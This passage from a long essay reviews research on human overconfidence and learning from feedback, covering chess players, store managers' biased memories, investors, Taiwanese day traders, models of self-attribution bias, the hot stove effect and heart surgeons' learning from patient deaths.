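Chess ratings avoid most of the statistical objection because they are based on many games played before the survey. Chance still has a small effect. With K at 20 and no draws, the rating of a player whose strength never changes will vary around its proper level with a standard deviation of about 40 points. If the standard deviation across all players is 300, chance accounts for 40² ÷ 300², or about 2%, of the differences in rating. For a player rated 500 points below average, about 9 of those points are due to bad luck. The science test used by Nuhfer and colleagues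 had a reliability of 0.84, so chance accounts for about 16% of the differences in score. If chess ratings were no more reliable than that, bad luck would account for about 80 of the same player's 500 points, enough to produce much of a Dunning-Kruger pattern.

Chance can't explain why players overestimate themselves on average, because it makes weak players look more overconfident and strong players less so, and these errors cancel out across the group. Elo ratings also avoid a problem with percentiles, where a student at the bottom of a class can only err by guessing too high. A weak chess player can still guess a rating below her own.

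The chess study supports the pattern Kruger and Dunning described better than most earlier research does, but it fits their explanation rather badly. A player rated 1100 can read her rating on the tournament scoreboard even if she can't recognise a good move. *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, in APS Observer, nevertheless presents the result as a clear illustration of how unskilled people miss what they don't know. Sanchez and Dunning's "beginner's bubble" does not explain the result well either. In their account, complete novices are not overconfident but become so after a little experience, until their skill catches up. That may apply to newcomers, but most of the surveyed players had been competing for much longer.

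Perhaps weak players discount their losses because so many losses come from obvious blunders, such as leaving the queen where an opponent can take it. A player may feel that these blunders don't reflect her real ability, but avoiding them is part of playing strength, and her opponents make them too. Discounting losses this way would be a case of self-attribution bias, which economists have built into formal models of how traders learn. The survey did not test this explanation.

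### What a rating leaves out

Young tentatively suggests that if overconfidence is this deep-seated, better feedback would probably do little to reduce it in medicine or investing. That seems too pessimistic, because a chess rating gives different feedback from calibration training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees saw how often they were right at each level of confidence, and they improved after one session. A chess player can see from her rating how strong she is, but nobody shows her how her predictions compare with her results.

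Keren thought bridge experts were well calibrated because they had related cases, feedback, and practice at estimating probabilities. Tournament chess players also get related cases and feedback, but they don't normally state a probability of winning before each game. Without such predictions, they can more easily treat every disappointing tournament as an exception.

Simons's *Unskilled and optimistic* cites a study in which Park and Santos-Pinto asked chess and poker players to predict their final scores before a tournament. The players predicted higher scores than they achieved, and the weaker players were more overconfident. A useful experiment would repeat the exercise before every tournament for a year and show each player the running difference between her predictions and her scores.

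The players also have little to lose by overestimating their strength. A player who loses a game loses rating points and some standing, but she loses the same amount whether or not she expected to be beaten. Like Sosa's competition archer, she can't decline a game because the opponent is too strong.

### Managers who predict their own rank

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied managers who each ran one store in a large chain. Every quarter, the firm ranked the managers on profit (measured against a target adjusted for the store's characteristics), sales growth, and evaluations by an undercover shopper and a regional manager. The median bonus was about 22% of base salary for the quarter. It was about 36% in the top fifth of the ranking and 13% in the bottom fifth.

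Each manager received a table with the complete ranking and discussed the results with a senior manager. The firm told managers that rank was the main measure of how good they were at the job, and it held parties for those near the top. Managers with a poor rank lost both money and standing.

In late 2015, 239 managers took part in the study during regular company meetings. They predicted which fifth of the ranking they would finish in that quarter, and would earn about $22 if they were right. A third predicted the top fifth, and about a tenth predicted the bottom fifth. 47% of the managers predicted too high a rank, and 17% predicted too low a rank.

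Such lopsided errors don't by themselves prove overconfidence, because each manager had to name only the fifth they were most likely to finish in. Suppose 60 of 100 managers each have a 30% chance of finishing in the top fifth and a 17.5% chance of finishing in each of the others. All 60 should predict the top fifth, even though it has only 20 places. Together they would take about 18 of those places, leaving about two for the other 40 managers.

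Huffman and colleagues compared each manager's predictions with what the manager should have expected from past rankings, which helped predict later ones. On average, 43% of managers in the top fifth stayed there the next quarter, while only 5% of those in the bottom fifth rose to the top fifth.

| What the manager should have predicted | Predicted higher | Predicted lower |
|---|---|---|
| Best statistical forecast from earlier ranks | 48% | 21% |
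| The manager's most frequent past result | 43% | 25% |
| Result of ideal (Bayesian) learning from past ranks | 45% | 26% |
| The same, with the best-fitting private information | 43% | 25% |

A manager might have private information that the rankings don't yet reflect, such as the recent closing of a rival shop. Huffman and colleagues looked for the pattern of private information that would best explain the managers' predictions, but even that pattern hardly helped explain them. If all managers interpret their information correctly, good news for some must be balanced by bad news for others, so private information can't justify too much optimism across the whole group.

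Experience did not help either. Of the managers with more than two years in the job, 47% were overconfident by the ideal-learning standard, slightly more than in the whole group. They predicted their rank correctly 35% of the time, compared with 36% for newer managers. By the researchers' calculations, two years should have been long enough to correct even a very inflated opinion of oneself.

The feedback may still have limited the managers' errors. Huffman and colleagues cite a study of truck drivers by Burks and others in which 95% of those in the worst fifth on a numeracy test predicted that they would be in the middle fifth or higher. About 51% of the managers who finished in the worst fifth had predicted the same of themselves. The two groups differ in many ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The managers' predictions also correlated with their results, at 0.47, which suggests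 that they learned something from the rankings even though they stayed overconfident.

Like the chess players, the managers seem to have suffered little from misjudging themselves. Overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, although they hired fewer assistant managers and gave employees less discretion. The firm paid managers for ranking well, and they could do that without predicting their rank accurately.

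### Remembering a better rank

In the same meetings, the managers had to recall their second-quarter rank, which they had learned roughly two months earlier, without looking it up. They would earn $1.50 for coming within ten places. Only about one in five came that close, while 56% remembered a rank more than ten places too good and 24% remembered one more than ten places too bad. On average, managers remembered finishing more than 30 places higher than they had.

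Ordinary forgetting should produce errors in both directions. Managers at the bottom can only err upward, but the result was similar when Huffman and colleagues left out the bottom fifth. The best performers remembered their ranks quite accurately. Managers also distorted their memories of their own results more than their memories of the part of the bonus that depended on all the stores in their area, as one would expect if they wanted to think well of themselves.

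Economists call beliefs "motivated" when people hold them partly because they are pleasant or useful. A manager might enjoy thinking she is good at her job, or might work harder if she expects to succeed. Either would give her a reason to forget a bad quarter.

Managers who remembered their past performance too favorably were more likely to make overconfident predictions. After controlling for actual results and for other differences between managers, such as age and experience, Huffman and colleagues found that managers who remembered a rank one standard deviation better predicted a result about half a quintile higher. Their actual rank in the quarter they were recalling was half as strongly linked to their predictions, and that link was not statistically significant. The managers seem to have based their forecasts mainly on their record as they remembered it.

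However, overconfidence may cause the false memories rather than result from them. A manager who has forgotten her rank has to guess it, and if she already thinks she is excellent, she will guess a good one. Huffman and colleagues acknowledge that the same motive could also produce both.

A model that included biased memory came much closer to the managers' actual predictions. Measured against this model, 24% of managers predicted too high a rank and 23% too low, so the excess of overly optimistic predictions almost disappeared. But the researchers had used each manager's prediction to decide whether to treat her as someone who distorted her memories, which makes a close fit easier. They report that versions without this flexibility also did better than the models without biased memory, which makes the result more convincing.

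### How unwelcome feedback fades

*The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) reports experiments in which positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, whereas the effect of negative feedback faded. According to Huffman and colleagues' summary, people's memories of feedback on a test of cognitive ability were accurate immediately afterwards, so they had understood the bad news, but their memories were biased a month later. The bias was smaller when Zimmermann paid for accurate beliefs, which suggests that people still had some of the information, or that they relied less on flattering guesses when these cost them money.

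This gives a reason to doubt that people learn best from painful errors. If people tend to forget feedback because it is unwelcome, they could remember a more painful error less accurately. Zimmermann's results do not show that this happens with larger losses, and a disaster may be very hard to forget. But they do show that the immediate effect of a failure does not reliably predict what someone will believe about herself later. A study that measures confidence only on the day of the feedback would miss the change.

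Other evidence is less favourable to motivated forgetting. In *A (dynamic) investigation of stereotypes, belief‐updating, and behavior*, Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar gave people feedback on verbal and mathematical tasks and tested them again a week later. Before the feedback, men were more optimistic than women, especially about mathematics. Much of this gap remained a week later, particularly among people who had received negative feedback, but the researchers conclude that motivated reasoning does not explain their results well. Their study used a shorter interval than Zimmermann's and looked at differences between men and women, so it is not a direct replication.

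Investors can also misremember their results even though their accounts record them exactly. Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, asked investors to recall their most important recent trades and then look up the actual returns. The investors remembered better returns than they had earned, and those with the largest errors were more overconfident and traded more often. The first of the three studies had 401 participants, and all three together had about 900, according to The Conversation's *Why are investors so cocky?*.

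The second study separated two kinds of memory error, distortion and selective forgetting. Suppose an investor makes five equal trades that return 20%, 10%, −5%, −15% and −20%, an average loss of 2%. If she distorts the last result, remembering it as −10%, her remembered average rises to zero. If she forgets that trade but recalls the other four correctly, she remembers an average gain of 2.5%. Walters and Fernbach found both errors, and each was separately linked to overconfidence.

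Personal responsibility seems to bias memory. *Investor Memory* (2021), by Katrin Gödker, Peiran Jiao and Paul Smeets, reports an experiment in which people remembered too many good results and too few bad ones from investments they had chosen. People who only observed the results, or had not chosen their investments, did not have this bias. Those who had chosen their investments became too optimistic and reinvested even when this lowered their expected return. Poor memory for numbers should have affected the observers too, so the experiment supports an explanation based on motivation more directly than the survey of managers does.

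### A forgotten record and a discounted one

Both chess players and managers overestimated themselves, but the evidence suggests they did so for different reasons. Many managers could not correctly remember the results they should have based their predictions on, while the chess players knew their ratings and claimed to be better anyway. Moore and Healy's account, in which people misjudge their standing because they have poor information about themselves and others, doesn't fit the chess players well either, since their ratings give them both kinds of information.

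Another bias could lead people to discount a record without forgetting it. *A newly detected bias in self-evaluation* reports an experiment in which people reacted less to feedback as their opinion of themselves rose. Suppose someone who rates herself at 50 moves up 5 points after praise. At 55 she reacts less, so equally strong criticism moves her down only 4, and she finishes at 51 although the praise and criticism should have cancelled out. The measured bias was only about 1% of the strength of the feedback, so it alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 89 rating points.

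The two groups also answered different questions. The chess players gave a current rating that they see at every tournament, while the managers recalled one rank from months before. If researchers had asked the chess players for their score at a tournament months earlier, they too might have remembered it as better than it was. Perhaps they remember wins more clearly than losses, and therefore think the rating is unfair.

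If forgetting is the problem, people should become more realistic when they see the record again. Walters and Fernbach tested this in their third study, in which half of the investors looked up their past results before trading. According to INSEAD Knowledge, these investors made fewer trades and spent less of a $500 stake than those who relied on memory. The reminder did not completely remove their overconfidence, however, so part of it must have had another cause.

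## Day traders learning whether they can trade

A new day trader has no rating or past rank by which to judge her ability. Some economists argue that it makes sense for her to risk money to find out whether she is one of the few people who can profit from day trading. She will probably lose money, but she can then stop. If she turns out to be good, she may profit for years.

### Trading in order to learn

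Mahani and Bernhardt (2007), in *Financial Speculators' Underperformance*, modeled traders who reason this way. The model reproduces several facts that can look like irrationality: most speculators lose money, most newcomers lose and leave, and people trade more after doing well. Linnainmaa (2011), in *Why Do (Some) Households Trade So Much?*, fitted a learning model to data on Finnish households and concluded that people trade to learn even when they are pessimistic about their ability.

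Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how many people have the skill and how much it earns them. Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Fast or Slow*, the draft of a study of Taiwanese day traders, set out the arithmetic. Each year N people start trading, and n of them are skilled. An unskilled trader loses one dollar and quits after a year, while a skilled one earns S dollars a year for Y years. The average newcomer can then expect

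$$\text{lifetime profit}=\frac{nYS-(N-n)}{N}$$

If 10 of 100 newcomers are skilled and earn $1 a year for ten years, while the other 90 lose $1 each, the group makes $100 and loses $90, an average profit of 10 cents. All 100 were therefore right to try, even though 90 of them lost money. If only five are skilled, the average newcomer loses 45 cents and should stay out unless she has a particular reason to think she is one of the five.

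Researchers can add up what all traders earn in a year, though they can't observe what newcomers expect to earn over a lifetime. In a stable market with ten skilled starters a year, the 100 skilled and 90 unskilled traders active at any time together make $10 a year. With five skilled starters, the group loses $45. The yearly total always has the same sign as the average lifetime profit, so if day traders as a group lose money year after year, the average newcomer was wrong to expect a profit.

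### The day traders of Taiwan

*Learning, Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that Taiwan's day traders lost money as a group. It uses the complete records of the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006, including who made each trade. According to an earlier draft of the paper, almost 140,000 people day traded in an average month, or just under 1% of the adult population. After adjustment for market movements, they lost 0.07% a day before costs and about 0.24% after commissions and tax. Their combined result after costs was negative in all 15 years.

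Among people who had day traded on at least ten days, 44% were still day trading after one year and 15% after three. Losing traders quit sooner, as the rational account predicts, but smaller losses had much less effect. Compared with traders who were just breaking even, those who had lost between 0.85% and 0.9% a day quit at a 72% higher rate, and those who had lost between 0.25% and 0.3% a day quit at a 6% higher rate.

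Experienced traders reacted even less. Among those with at least 50 days of day trading, 95.3% of the unprofitable ones traded again within the next 12 months, compared with 96.4% of the profitable ones. Barber and colleagues emphasise how close these figures are, but the figures understate how much the traders learned. The researchers repeated the count every month, so about 4.7% of the losers and 3.6% of the winners were quitting each month. If those rates held for a year, 56% of the losers would remain, against 64% of the winners. The difference is real but small for people who already had 50 days of results.

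In the published study, traders with a history of losses generated 74% of day-trading volume. (In the draft, the figure is 72%, and the group includes anyone with at least ten days of day trading and no net profit to date.) Even among people with 400 or more days of experience, only 9% in an average month had made a net profit over their careers.

These traders could have learned a lot from their records. Unprofitable traders who had day traded on more than 80 days in the previous year made money, as a group, on only 920 of 3,728 days. In *The Cross-Section of Speculator Skill*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) ranked traders by one year's returns and followed them into the next. The top 500 then earned 0.38% a day after costs, while those with past losses lost 0.29%. Some people can evidently day trade profitably, but fewer than 1% of the roughly 450,000 who tried in an average year could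 do so reliably.

### What defenders of rational learning can answer

Both rational and biased learning could lead losing traders to quit. The traders' overall loss and the persistence of experienced losers are much harder to reconcile with rational learning. Most defenders of the rational account wrote before the Taiwan study appeared, but their work suggests several replies.

Rational people may make their first trades even though they expect to lose. Lubensky and Smith (2014), in *Learning from Speculating and the No Trade Theorem*, give an example in which half of all newcomers are skilled, but every newcomer expects to lose on the first trade because some of the people they trade with already know that they are skilled. The value of learning one's own skill exactly offsets that loss. Some unskilled traders get lucky on their first trade and stay, making up 5 in 13 of those who return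 for a second round. They overrate themselves, although they have drawn the right conclusion from misleading evidence.

The example can explain why some beginners are overconfident, but it fits Taiwan's day traders badly. Lubensky and Smith's traders break even on average over their lifetimes, while Taiwan's lost money as a group every year. Luck should also even out long before a trader's 400th day.

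Linnainmaa also found that realised returns considerably understate investors' true ability, possibly because people tend to quit after an unlucky run, so their records end at a low point. A short record is therefore a poor basis for judging an individual. The aggregate result doesn't change, because newcomers' expected losses include the money that unlucky traders lost.

Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, defend frequent trading on different grounds. They show that if American households are rational and face costs of adjusting their portfolios, those who trade most could still earn the lowest net returns. But households have reasons to trade other than beating the market, such as saving or spending, while day traders are almost certainly speculating.

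Day traders may also trade because they enjoy it. Barber and colleagues cite evidence that trading on the Taiwan exchange fell by about a quarter when the country introduced a national lottery. They doubt that day traders are seeking a lottery-like prize, since holding a single volatile share offers a better chance of a very large gain with far less effort. Some traders may still like placing frequent bets, and the researchers concede that they can't separate overconfidence from entertainment. The same problem arose with the infants who kept walking into the foam pit. Without asking the traders what they expected to earn, nobody can tell how many were mistaken about their ability and how many knew they would lose and didn't mind.

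### How traders can learn to be overconfident

If experienced losers do overrate themselves, self-attribution bias could explain why so many results haven't corrected them. Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean modelled this process in *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001). In their model, a trader doesn't know whether her ability is high or low. Ability is the chance that her private information about a share will prove right, which is H for a high-ability trader and L for a low-ability one.

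She starts with a probability φ that she is able and revises it after each result. After s successes in t trades, she puts the probability at

$$\Pr(\text{able})=\frac{\phi\,(\gamma H)^{s}(1-H)^{t-s}}{\phi\,(\gamma H)^{s}(1-H)^{t-s}+(1-\phi)\,L^{s}(1-L)^{t-s}}$$

The number γ measures the trader's bias. When γ is 1, she updates her beliefs about her ability correctly, by Bayes' rule. When γ is above 1, she gives each success too much weight as evidence of ability but weighs failures correctly.

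In this example, an able trader succeeds two times in three, an unable trader succeeds one time in three, and each trader starts out believing there is a 50% chance that she is able, or odds of 1 to 1. Each win doubles an unbiased learner's odds that she is able, and each loss halves them. For a biased learner with a γ of 1.5, a win triples the odds and a loss still halves them. The table shows two unable traders, one unbiased and one biased, who make the same nine trades and each win three, the expected number for an unable trader.

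| Trade | Result | Unbiased learner's belief that she is able | Biased learner's belief | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 1 | Win | 67% | 75% | 8 |
| 2 | Win | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 3 | Loss | 67% | 82% | 15 |
| 4 | Loss | 50% | 69% | 19 |
| 5 | Loss | 33% | 53% | 20 |
| 6 | Win | 50% | 77% | 27 |
| 7 | Loss | 33% | 63% | 30 |
| 8 | Loss | 20% | 46% | 26 |
| 9 | Loss | 11% | 30% | 19 |

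If gains and losses are the same size and trading is free, a trader should expect to lose money once she puts the chance that she is able below 50%. The unbiased learner reaches that point after the fifth trade and the biased learner after the eighth.

The difference between the biased and unbiased learners first grows and then shrinks. At the start there are no successes to misread, so the biased learner makes no error. Her early wins then lead her to overrate her ability. But an unable trader loses twice for every win, so over three typical trades even the biased learner lowers her odds of being able by a quarter (3 × ½ × ½ = ¾), while the unbiased learner halves hers. After 27 trades with nine wins, the unbiased learner puts the chance that she is able at 0.2% and the biased one at 7%. Able traders also become less overconfident with time, because both kinds of learner end up nearly certain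 of an ability they do have.

A stronger bias can prevent the correction altogether. With γ at 2, a win multiplies the odds by four, which cancels two losses, so an unable trader never gets closer to the truth, however long she trades. Above 2, she becomes more convinced of her ability as her losses accumulate. Gervais and Odean's model has such a threshold in general, though its value depends on the success rates.

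We can't tell from persistence alone whether a trader learns in this biased way. An unbiased learner who began 90% sure of her ability would still be 53% sure after the nine trades in the table. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the Taiwanese day traders who lost money may have started with very inflated beliefs, learned badly from their results, or both. Initial optimism alone is a less plausible explanation when a trader persists through a longer record of losses, because an unbiased learner should eventually change her mind.

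### Bigger bets after a winning week

A better test of self-attribution is whether traders respond differently to gains and losses. Ben-David, Birru and Prokopenya (2016) ran this test in *Uninformative Feedback and Risk Taking*, using data on 3,103 amateur currency traders who together made more than 1.1 million transactions. Half of their trades lasted 16 minutes or less, so feedback was almost immediate. It was also nearly useless as a guide to skill, because a trader's past results did not meaningfully predict later ones.

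Traders nevertheless placed larger bets after a good week, and the larger the gain, the more they increased them. The size of a loss made very little difference. They also raised their bets after a week with a tiny gain but not after a week with a tiny loss. An unbiased learner would have no reason to treat the two differently, because they are practically the same evidence.

The effects were stronger in a trader's first five or ten weeks, which fits the early peak in Gervais and Odean's model. However, the data included traders' bets but no statements of how confident they were. People may bet more freely with money they have just won without becoming more confident in their skill.

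The same traders made money on most of their trades, but their average loss was much larger than their average gain. Six gains of $10 and four losses of $20 leave a trader $20 poorer. If she judges herself by how often she wins, she will think she is doing well.

### Counting only the trades that are over

*Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Odean and Smeets, 2026) suggests that investors judge their ability by counting the shares they have sold at a gain and those they have sold at a loss, ignoring the shares they still own. This makes them vulnerable to the disposition effect, the well-documented habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping those that have fallen.

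An investor might buy five shares at $100 each, then see two rise to $110 and three fall to $90. She would be down $10, but if she sold only the two that rose, her record of sales would be two wins and no losses. By the unbiased learner's rule in the table, those two wins alone should make her 80% sure that she is able, while all five results should make her only 33% sure.

An experiment tested whether sales affect confidence by having 301 people pick stocks in an online game. Some stocks had a 60% chance of rising in each period and the others had a 40% chance. Participants had to guess which were which from past price changes. After each of the first four periods, the computer sold one of each participant's five stocks. For one randomly chosen group it sold a stock that had gained, and for the other a stock that had lost, whenever one was available.

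In one experiment, a computer made eight sales for each participant over two rounds, realising an average of 7.74 gains for the first group and 0.98 for the second. The two groups had done equally well, picking an average of 5.80 and 5.76 good stocks, and their portfolios were worth almost exactly the same. But the first group was more confident of beating most others if they played again, and overestimated how many good stocks they had picked, even though a separate screen had shown them the gains and losses on their unsold stocks. In a second experiment, people who had mostly realised gains were 13.1% more likely to buy too many risky stocks afterwards.

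The evidence from real investors is weaker. Among 1,479 customers of a Dutch bank, people rated themselves 0.36 percentile points higher for each additional gain they realised, net of losses, after allowing for actual performance. The effect is small, and the customers were hardly overconfident as a group, since on average they placed themselves at the 56th percentile and were actually at the 55th. They also seldom traded. Gödker and colleagues mention a study of Brazilian day traders, who responded to the number of profitable days, probably because they made too many trades to count.

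This error differs from self-attribution, since an investor can weigh every result fairly and still become overconfident if most of the results she counts are gains. Telling her to take more responsibility for her losses won't help if she hasn't counted them. She needs to include the shares she still holds. Barber and colleagues likewise valued positions still open at the end of the day when they measured the Taiwanese traders' returns, because a trader who closes only winning positions would otherwise look better than she is. The *Investor Memory* experiment described earlier found a further distortion, in what people recall about investments they chose themselves.

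### The hot stove effect

Learning from losses can also lead people to underrate themselves. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on a stove lid again, even a cold one. The effect arises because people who underrate an activity stop doing it and so never discover their mistake, while people who overrate it continue and discover theirs.

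An able trader who wins 55% of her trades has about a 20% chance (0.45 × 0.45) of losing her first two. If everyone who starts with two losses concludes that she can't trade and quits, about one able trader in five will leave with a wrong belief and make no more trades that could correct it. A trader who lacks ability and wins only 45% of the time has about a 30% chance of the same start. If the two kinds are equally common, about 40% of those who quit are able traders.

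Larger losses make able traders more likely to quit by mistake if they force people to stop sooner, because traders then see fewer results before deciding. Suppose each loss were half as large, so that a trader could afford four in a row before giving up. Only 4% of able traders would then quit after losing their first four trades, compared with 9% of unable ones, and able traders would make up 31% of these early leavers.

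*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias arises even if people don't quit entirely but only take fewer further samples after a bad start. In its example, the payoff from an activity averages zero. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive and only once more if it is negative. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten new ones dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the single new payoff dilutes them much less, and the expected final average is −2/3.

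Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the learner's average is too low overall. If each payoff has a standard deviation of 1, the average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time. This happens even though the learner calculates correctly and doesn't tend to dwell on bad news.

A perfect Bayesian avoids part of the problem by allowing for how little she has seen. Suppose 1,000 such traders, half of them able, all start out thinking they have a 50% chance of being able. Those who begin with two losses quit, and everyone else trades long enough to learn whether they are able. About 252 quit, and they should put their chance of being able at 40%, which is the share of quitters who are able. Of the rest, 399 learn that they are able and 349 that they aren't. The average belief is still 50%, but about 60% of the traders now rate their chances below where they started.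 Denrell proved more generally that when payoffs and prior beliefs both follow a normal distribution, and learners sample more after a good start, most Bayesian learners end up below the prior average even though their beliefs are unbiased on average.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, as does forgetting. A trader who gives little weight to her first losses is less likely to quit if she is skilled, but she will also stay longer if she isn't. That can be expensive, as it was for experienced traders in Taiwan who kept trading despite their losses.

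So few people have the skill to day trade that quitting too early probably does little harm across the population as a whole. If 1% of newcomers are able, with the same success rates as before, only about one in 150 of those who quit after two opening losses is able. The true share is hard to establish, though, because Barber and colleagues could identify skilled traders only among those who kept trading. Where ability is common, the hot stove effect would lead far more able people to quit.

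Unlike Twain's cat, a day trader who has quit can test her judgment without trying again. Share prices are public, so she can write down what she would have bought and sold and check the results. A beginner can do the same before risking any money and learn at least part of how skilled she is, although Lubensky and Smith's model assumes that people can learn this only by attempting to trade. The exercise leaves out the difficulty of getting the price she wants and the pressure of having her savings at stake, so a good record on paper might still overstate her ability.

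## Heart surgeons and repeated failure

A trader who has quit can still test her judgement with hypothetical trades, but a surgeon has to perform a new operation to find out whether she is good at it, and her patients bear the consequences of her errors. If grave errors teach people their limits, surgeons who have lost patients should have learned a great deal.

Two large studies followed heart surgeons' results as their patients' deaths accumulated, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions about what the surgeons learned. Both measured only how later patients fared. The physicians in the earlier studies stated their confidence in a diagnosis, but nobody asked these surgeons to judge their own ability. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence about self-knowledge, because a surgeon's results can improve or worsen without any change in how accurately she judges her ability.

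### A new operation in Massachusetts

In a coronary bypass operation, a surgeon uses another blood vessel to carry blood past a blocked heart artery. Surgeons used to stop the heart to do this. In the late 1990s, some began to operate on a beating heart, which avoids the risks of stopping and restarting it but demands more dexterity. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, analysed 6,516 beating-heart operations that 71 surgeons performed in Massachusetts between October 1999 and September 2009.

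An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, as about 3% did. All others counted as successes, even if the patient barely survived.

Surgeons who accept sicker patients will lose more of them, so the researchers allowed for each patient's age, sex, race and recorded illnesses, such as diabetes, kidney failure and earlier heart attacks. They also gave each surgeon and each hospital a separate baseline, and each month too, so that better equipment would not look like learning. They then related a patient's risk to four running totals, which covered the surgeon's own past successes and deaths with the technique and those of the other surgeons at the same hospital:

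$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\text{baseline}-0.0073\,S_{\text{own}}+0.171\,D_{\text{own}}-0.0002\,S_{\text{others}}-0.035\,D_{\text{others}}$$

Each death among a surgeon's own patients raised a later patient's odds of dying by about 19%, which would increase a 3% risk to about 3.5%. Each success lowered the odds by 0.7%, so it took 23 or 24 successes to offset one death.

The surgeons still improved overall, because they had about 32 successes for every death. By these estimates, 100 operations with three deaths would lower the next patient's odds of death by about 18%.

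Other surgeons' results had the opposite pattern. Each death among a colleague's patients lowered the odds of a surgeon's own patient dying by about 3.5%, though this estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Colleagues' successes had no detectable effect. Neither did deaths at other hospitals, which counts against the idea that surgeons everywhere were simply improving as deaths accumulated.

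### Whose fault was it?

KC and colleagues had predicted this pattern from attribution theory, which deals with how people explain successes and failures. Besides the self-attribution bias that Gervais and Odean built into their model of traders, the theory predicts that people blame other people's failures on those people's actions. A surgeon who blames a death on the patient's weak heart has no reason to change her technique. If a colleague loses a similar patient, she may suspect the colleague's technique and look for a mistake to avoid.

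The researchers had no data on whom the surgeons blamed, and they acknowledge that their design can't identify the mechanism. If surgeons blamed circumstances, that would better explain why they failed to improve after a death than why they got worse. KC and colleagues suggest that a surgeon who doesn't look for her mistake may become more committed to a faulty method. They add that inquiry boards and the threat of a lawsuit give her an incentive to explain the mistake away, which would make serious errors harder to learn from.

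Failure may also shake surgeons for a while. Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos (2020), in *The effect of failure on performance over time*, found that recent failures harmed performance in cardiac surgery, and that the harm was smaller when the surgical team had worked together before. Surgeons should recover if they are only shaken, but may not if they persist with a faulty method.

A patient's death did less harm to surgeons who had more past successes. In a version of the model that allows for this, the effect of one more death shrinks with every success and reaches zero at about 276 successes. But the average surgeon in the data performed only 92 of these operations in ten years. KC and colleagues think past success may make a death less threatening to a surgeon's opinion of herself, or help her understand what went wrong.

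### A turning point in California

Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures?*, studied 307 surgeons who performed bypass operations at 133 California hospitals between 2003 and 2018. They found that surgeons' results improved as deaths accumulated, up to a point, and then worsened. An earlier version of the study, in Park (2023), *Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare*, used data on 177,574 operations and 4,216 deaths.

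Park measured a surgeon's results by the share of patients who survived, adjusted for how many deaths the state expected given the patients' condition. She related this share to the deaths the surgeon had accumulated at the same hospital by the end of the previous two-year period. Older deaths counted for less. If F is this discounted number of deaths, its estimated effect on the log odds of survival is

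$$0.245\,F-0.005\,F^2$$

which is highest when F = 0.245 ÷ (2 × 0.005), or about 24.5. The first death raises the odds of survival for later patients by about 27%, which would cut a death rate of 2.6% to about 2.1%. Going from ten deaths to eleven raises the odds by 15%, and going from 30 to 31 lowers them by 6%.

Few surgeons came near the turning point. The average was 4.6 discounted deaths and the maximum was 36.9. At the overall death rate of 2.4%, a surgeon would need more than 1,000 operations at one hospital to reach the turning point, so those beyond it were either extremely busy or losing unusually many patients. The paper's estimates imply that most of the surgeons were still improving, although its title refers to giving up.

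Lee and Park explain the curve by two opposing forces. Each death gives the surgeon more to learn from, but repeated deaths wear down her motivation through distress and a growing temptation to blame something else. They expected surgeons with more faith in their ability to learn to keep trying for longer. The turning point did come later for surgeons who had trained at a leading heart hospital, were Fellows of the American College of Surgeons, or spent most of their working time on patient care. Park's coefficients give these approximate turning points, in discounted deaths:

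| Qualification | Surgeons with it | Surgeons without it |
|---|---|---|
| Training at a leading hospital | 35 | 22 |
| Fellow of the College | 28 | 19 |
| Mostly patient care | 24 | 10 |

The figures are rough because the published coefficients are rounded. The 35, for example, could be anything from 26 to 52. The 10 also depends on a small group, since only about 6% of the observations came from surgeons who did not spend most of their time on patient care.

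Nobody measured the surgeons' faith in their ability to learn. Lee and Park inferred it from these qualifications. Their account also fits poorly with the finding that, in all three comparisons, the better-qualified surgeons improved less with each early death than the others did. If they had started with more motivation, they should have gained more from the first deaths as well as continuing to learn for longer, though perhaps they had less to correct.

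### Why the two studies disagree

The surgeons in Massachusetts averaged fewer than three deaths each. In California, surgeons with so few deaths were improving quickly. Park suggests that earlier studies may have conflicted because some covered people with very few failures or very many. That could explain why a study found little learning, but not why surgeons with few deaths got worse.

The statistical method may explain part of the conflict. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, show that the usual way of measuring learning from failure can make random results look like learning. They generated random lists of successes and failures, then used the running totals of both to predict the next result. Success seemed more likely after more past failures and less likely after more past successes.

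This happens because the total of past failures stays the same between one failure and the next, while the total of successes keeps growing. Within each such stretch, the failure always comes when the total of successes is at its highest. The calculation therefore treats successes as dangerous and failures as helpful. Usual tests of significance also go wrong with such totals, and they declare far too many chance results significant. (The journal Strategy Science gave the paper its best-paper award in 2026.)

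KC and colleagues used this method, but their surgeons got worse after their own patients died, whereas the bias makes surgeons appear to improve. Bennett and Snyder call the study an exception. The bias therefore can't have created the decline, although the significance tests remain doubtful.

The early improvement in California is more open to doubt, because the bias runs in the same direction. Lee and Park knew of the problem, so they gave old deaths less weight, tested for one of the two statistical faults and tried a different type of model. The curve remained. Yet when Park added deaths to her model, the estimated effect of past operations changed from slightly helpful to clearly harmful, which would mean that practice made surgeons worse. Bennett and Snyder's random data produced the same pattern.

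Regression to the mean could have a similar effect. Suppose a surgeon whose skill never changes loses six of her first 100 patients through bad luck, then two of the next 100 and two of the 100 after that. Compared with her own average, she seems to have improved after a run of deaths.

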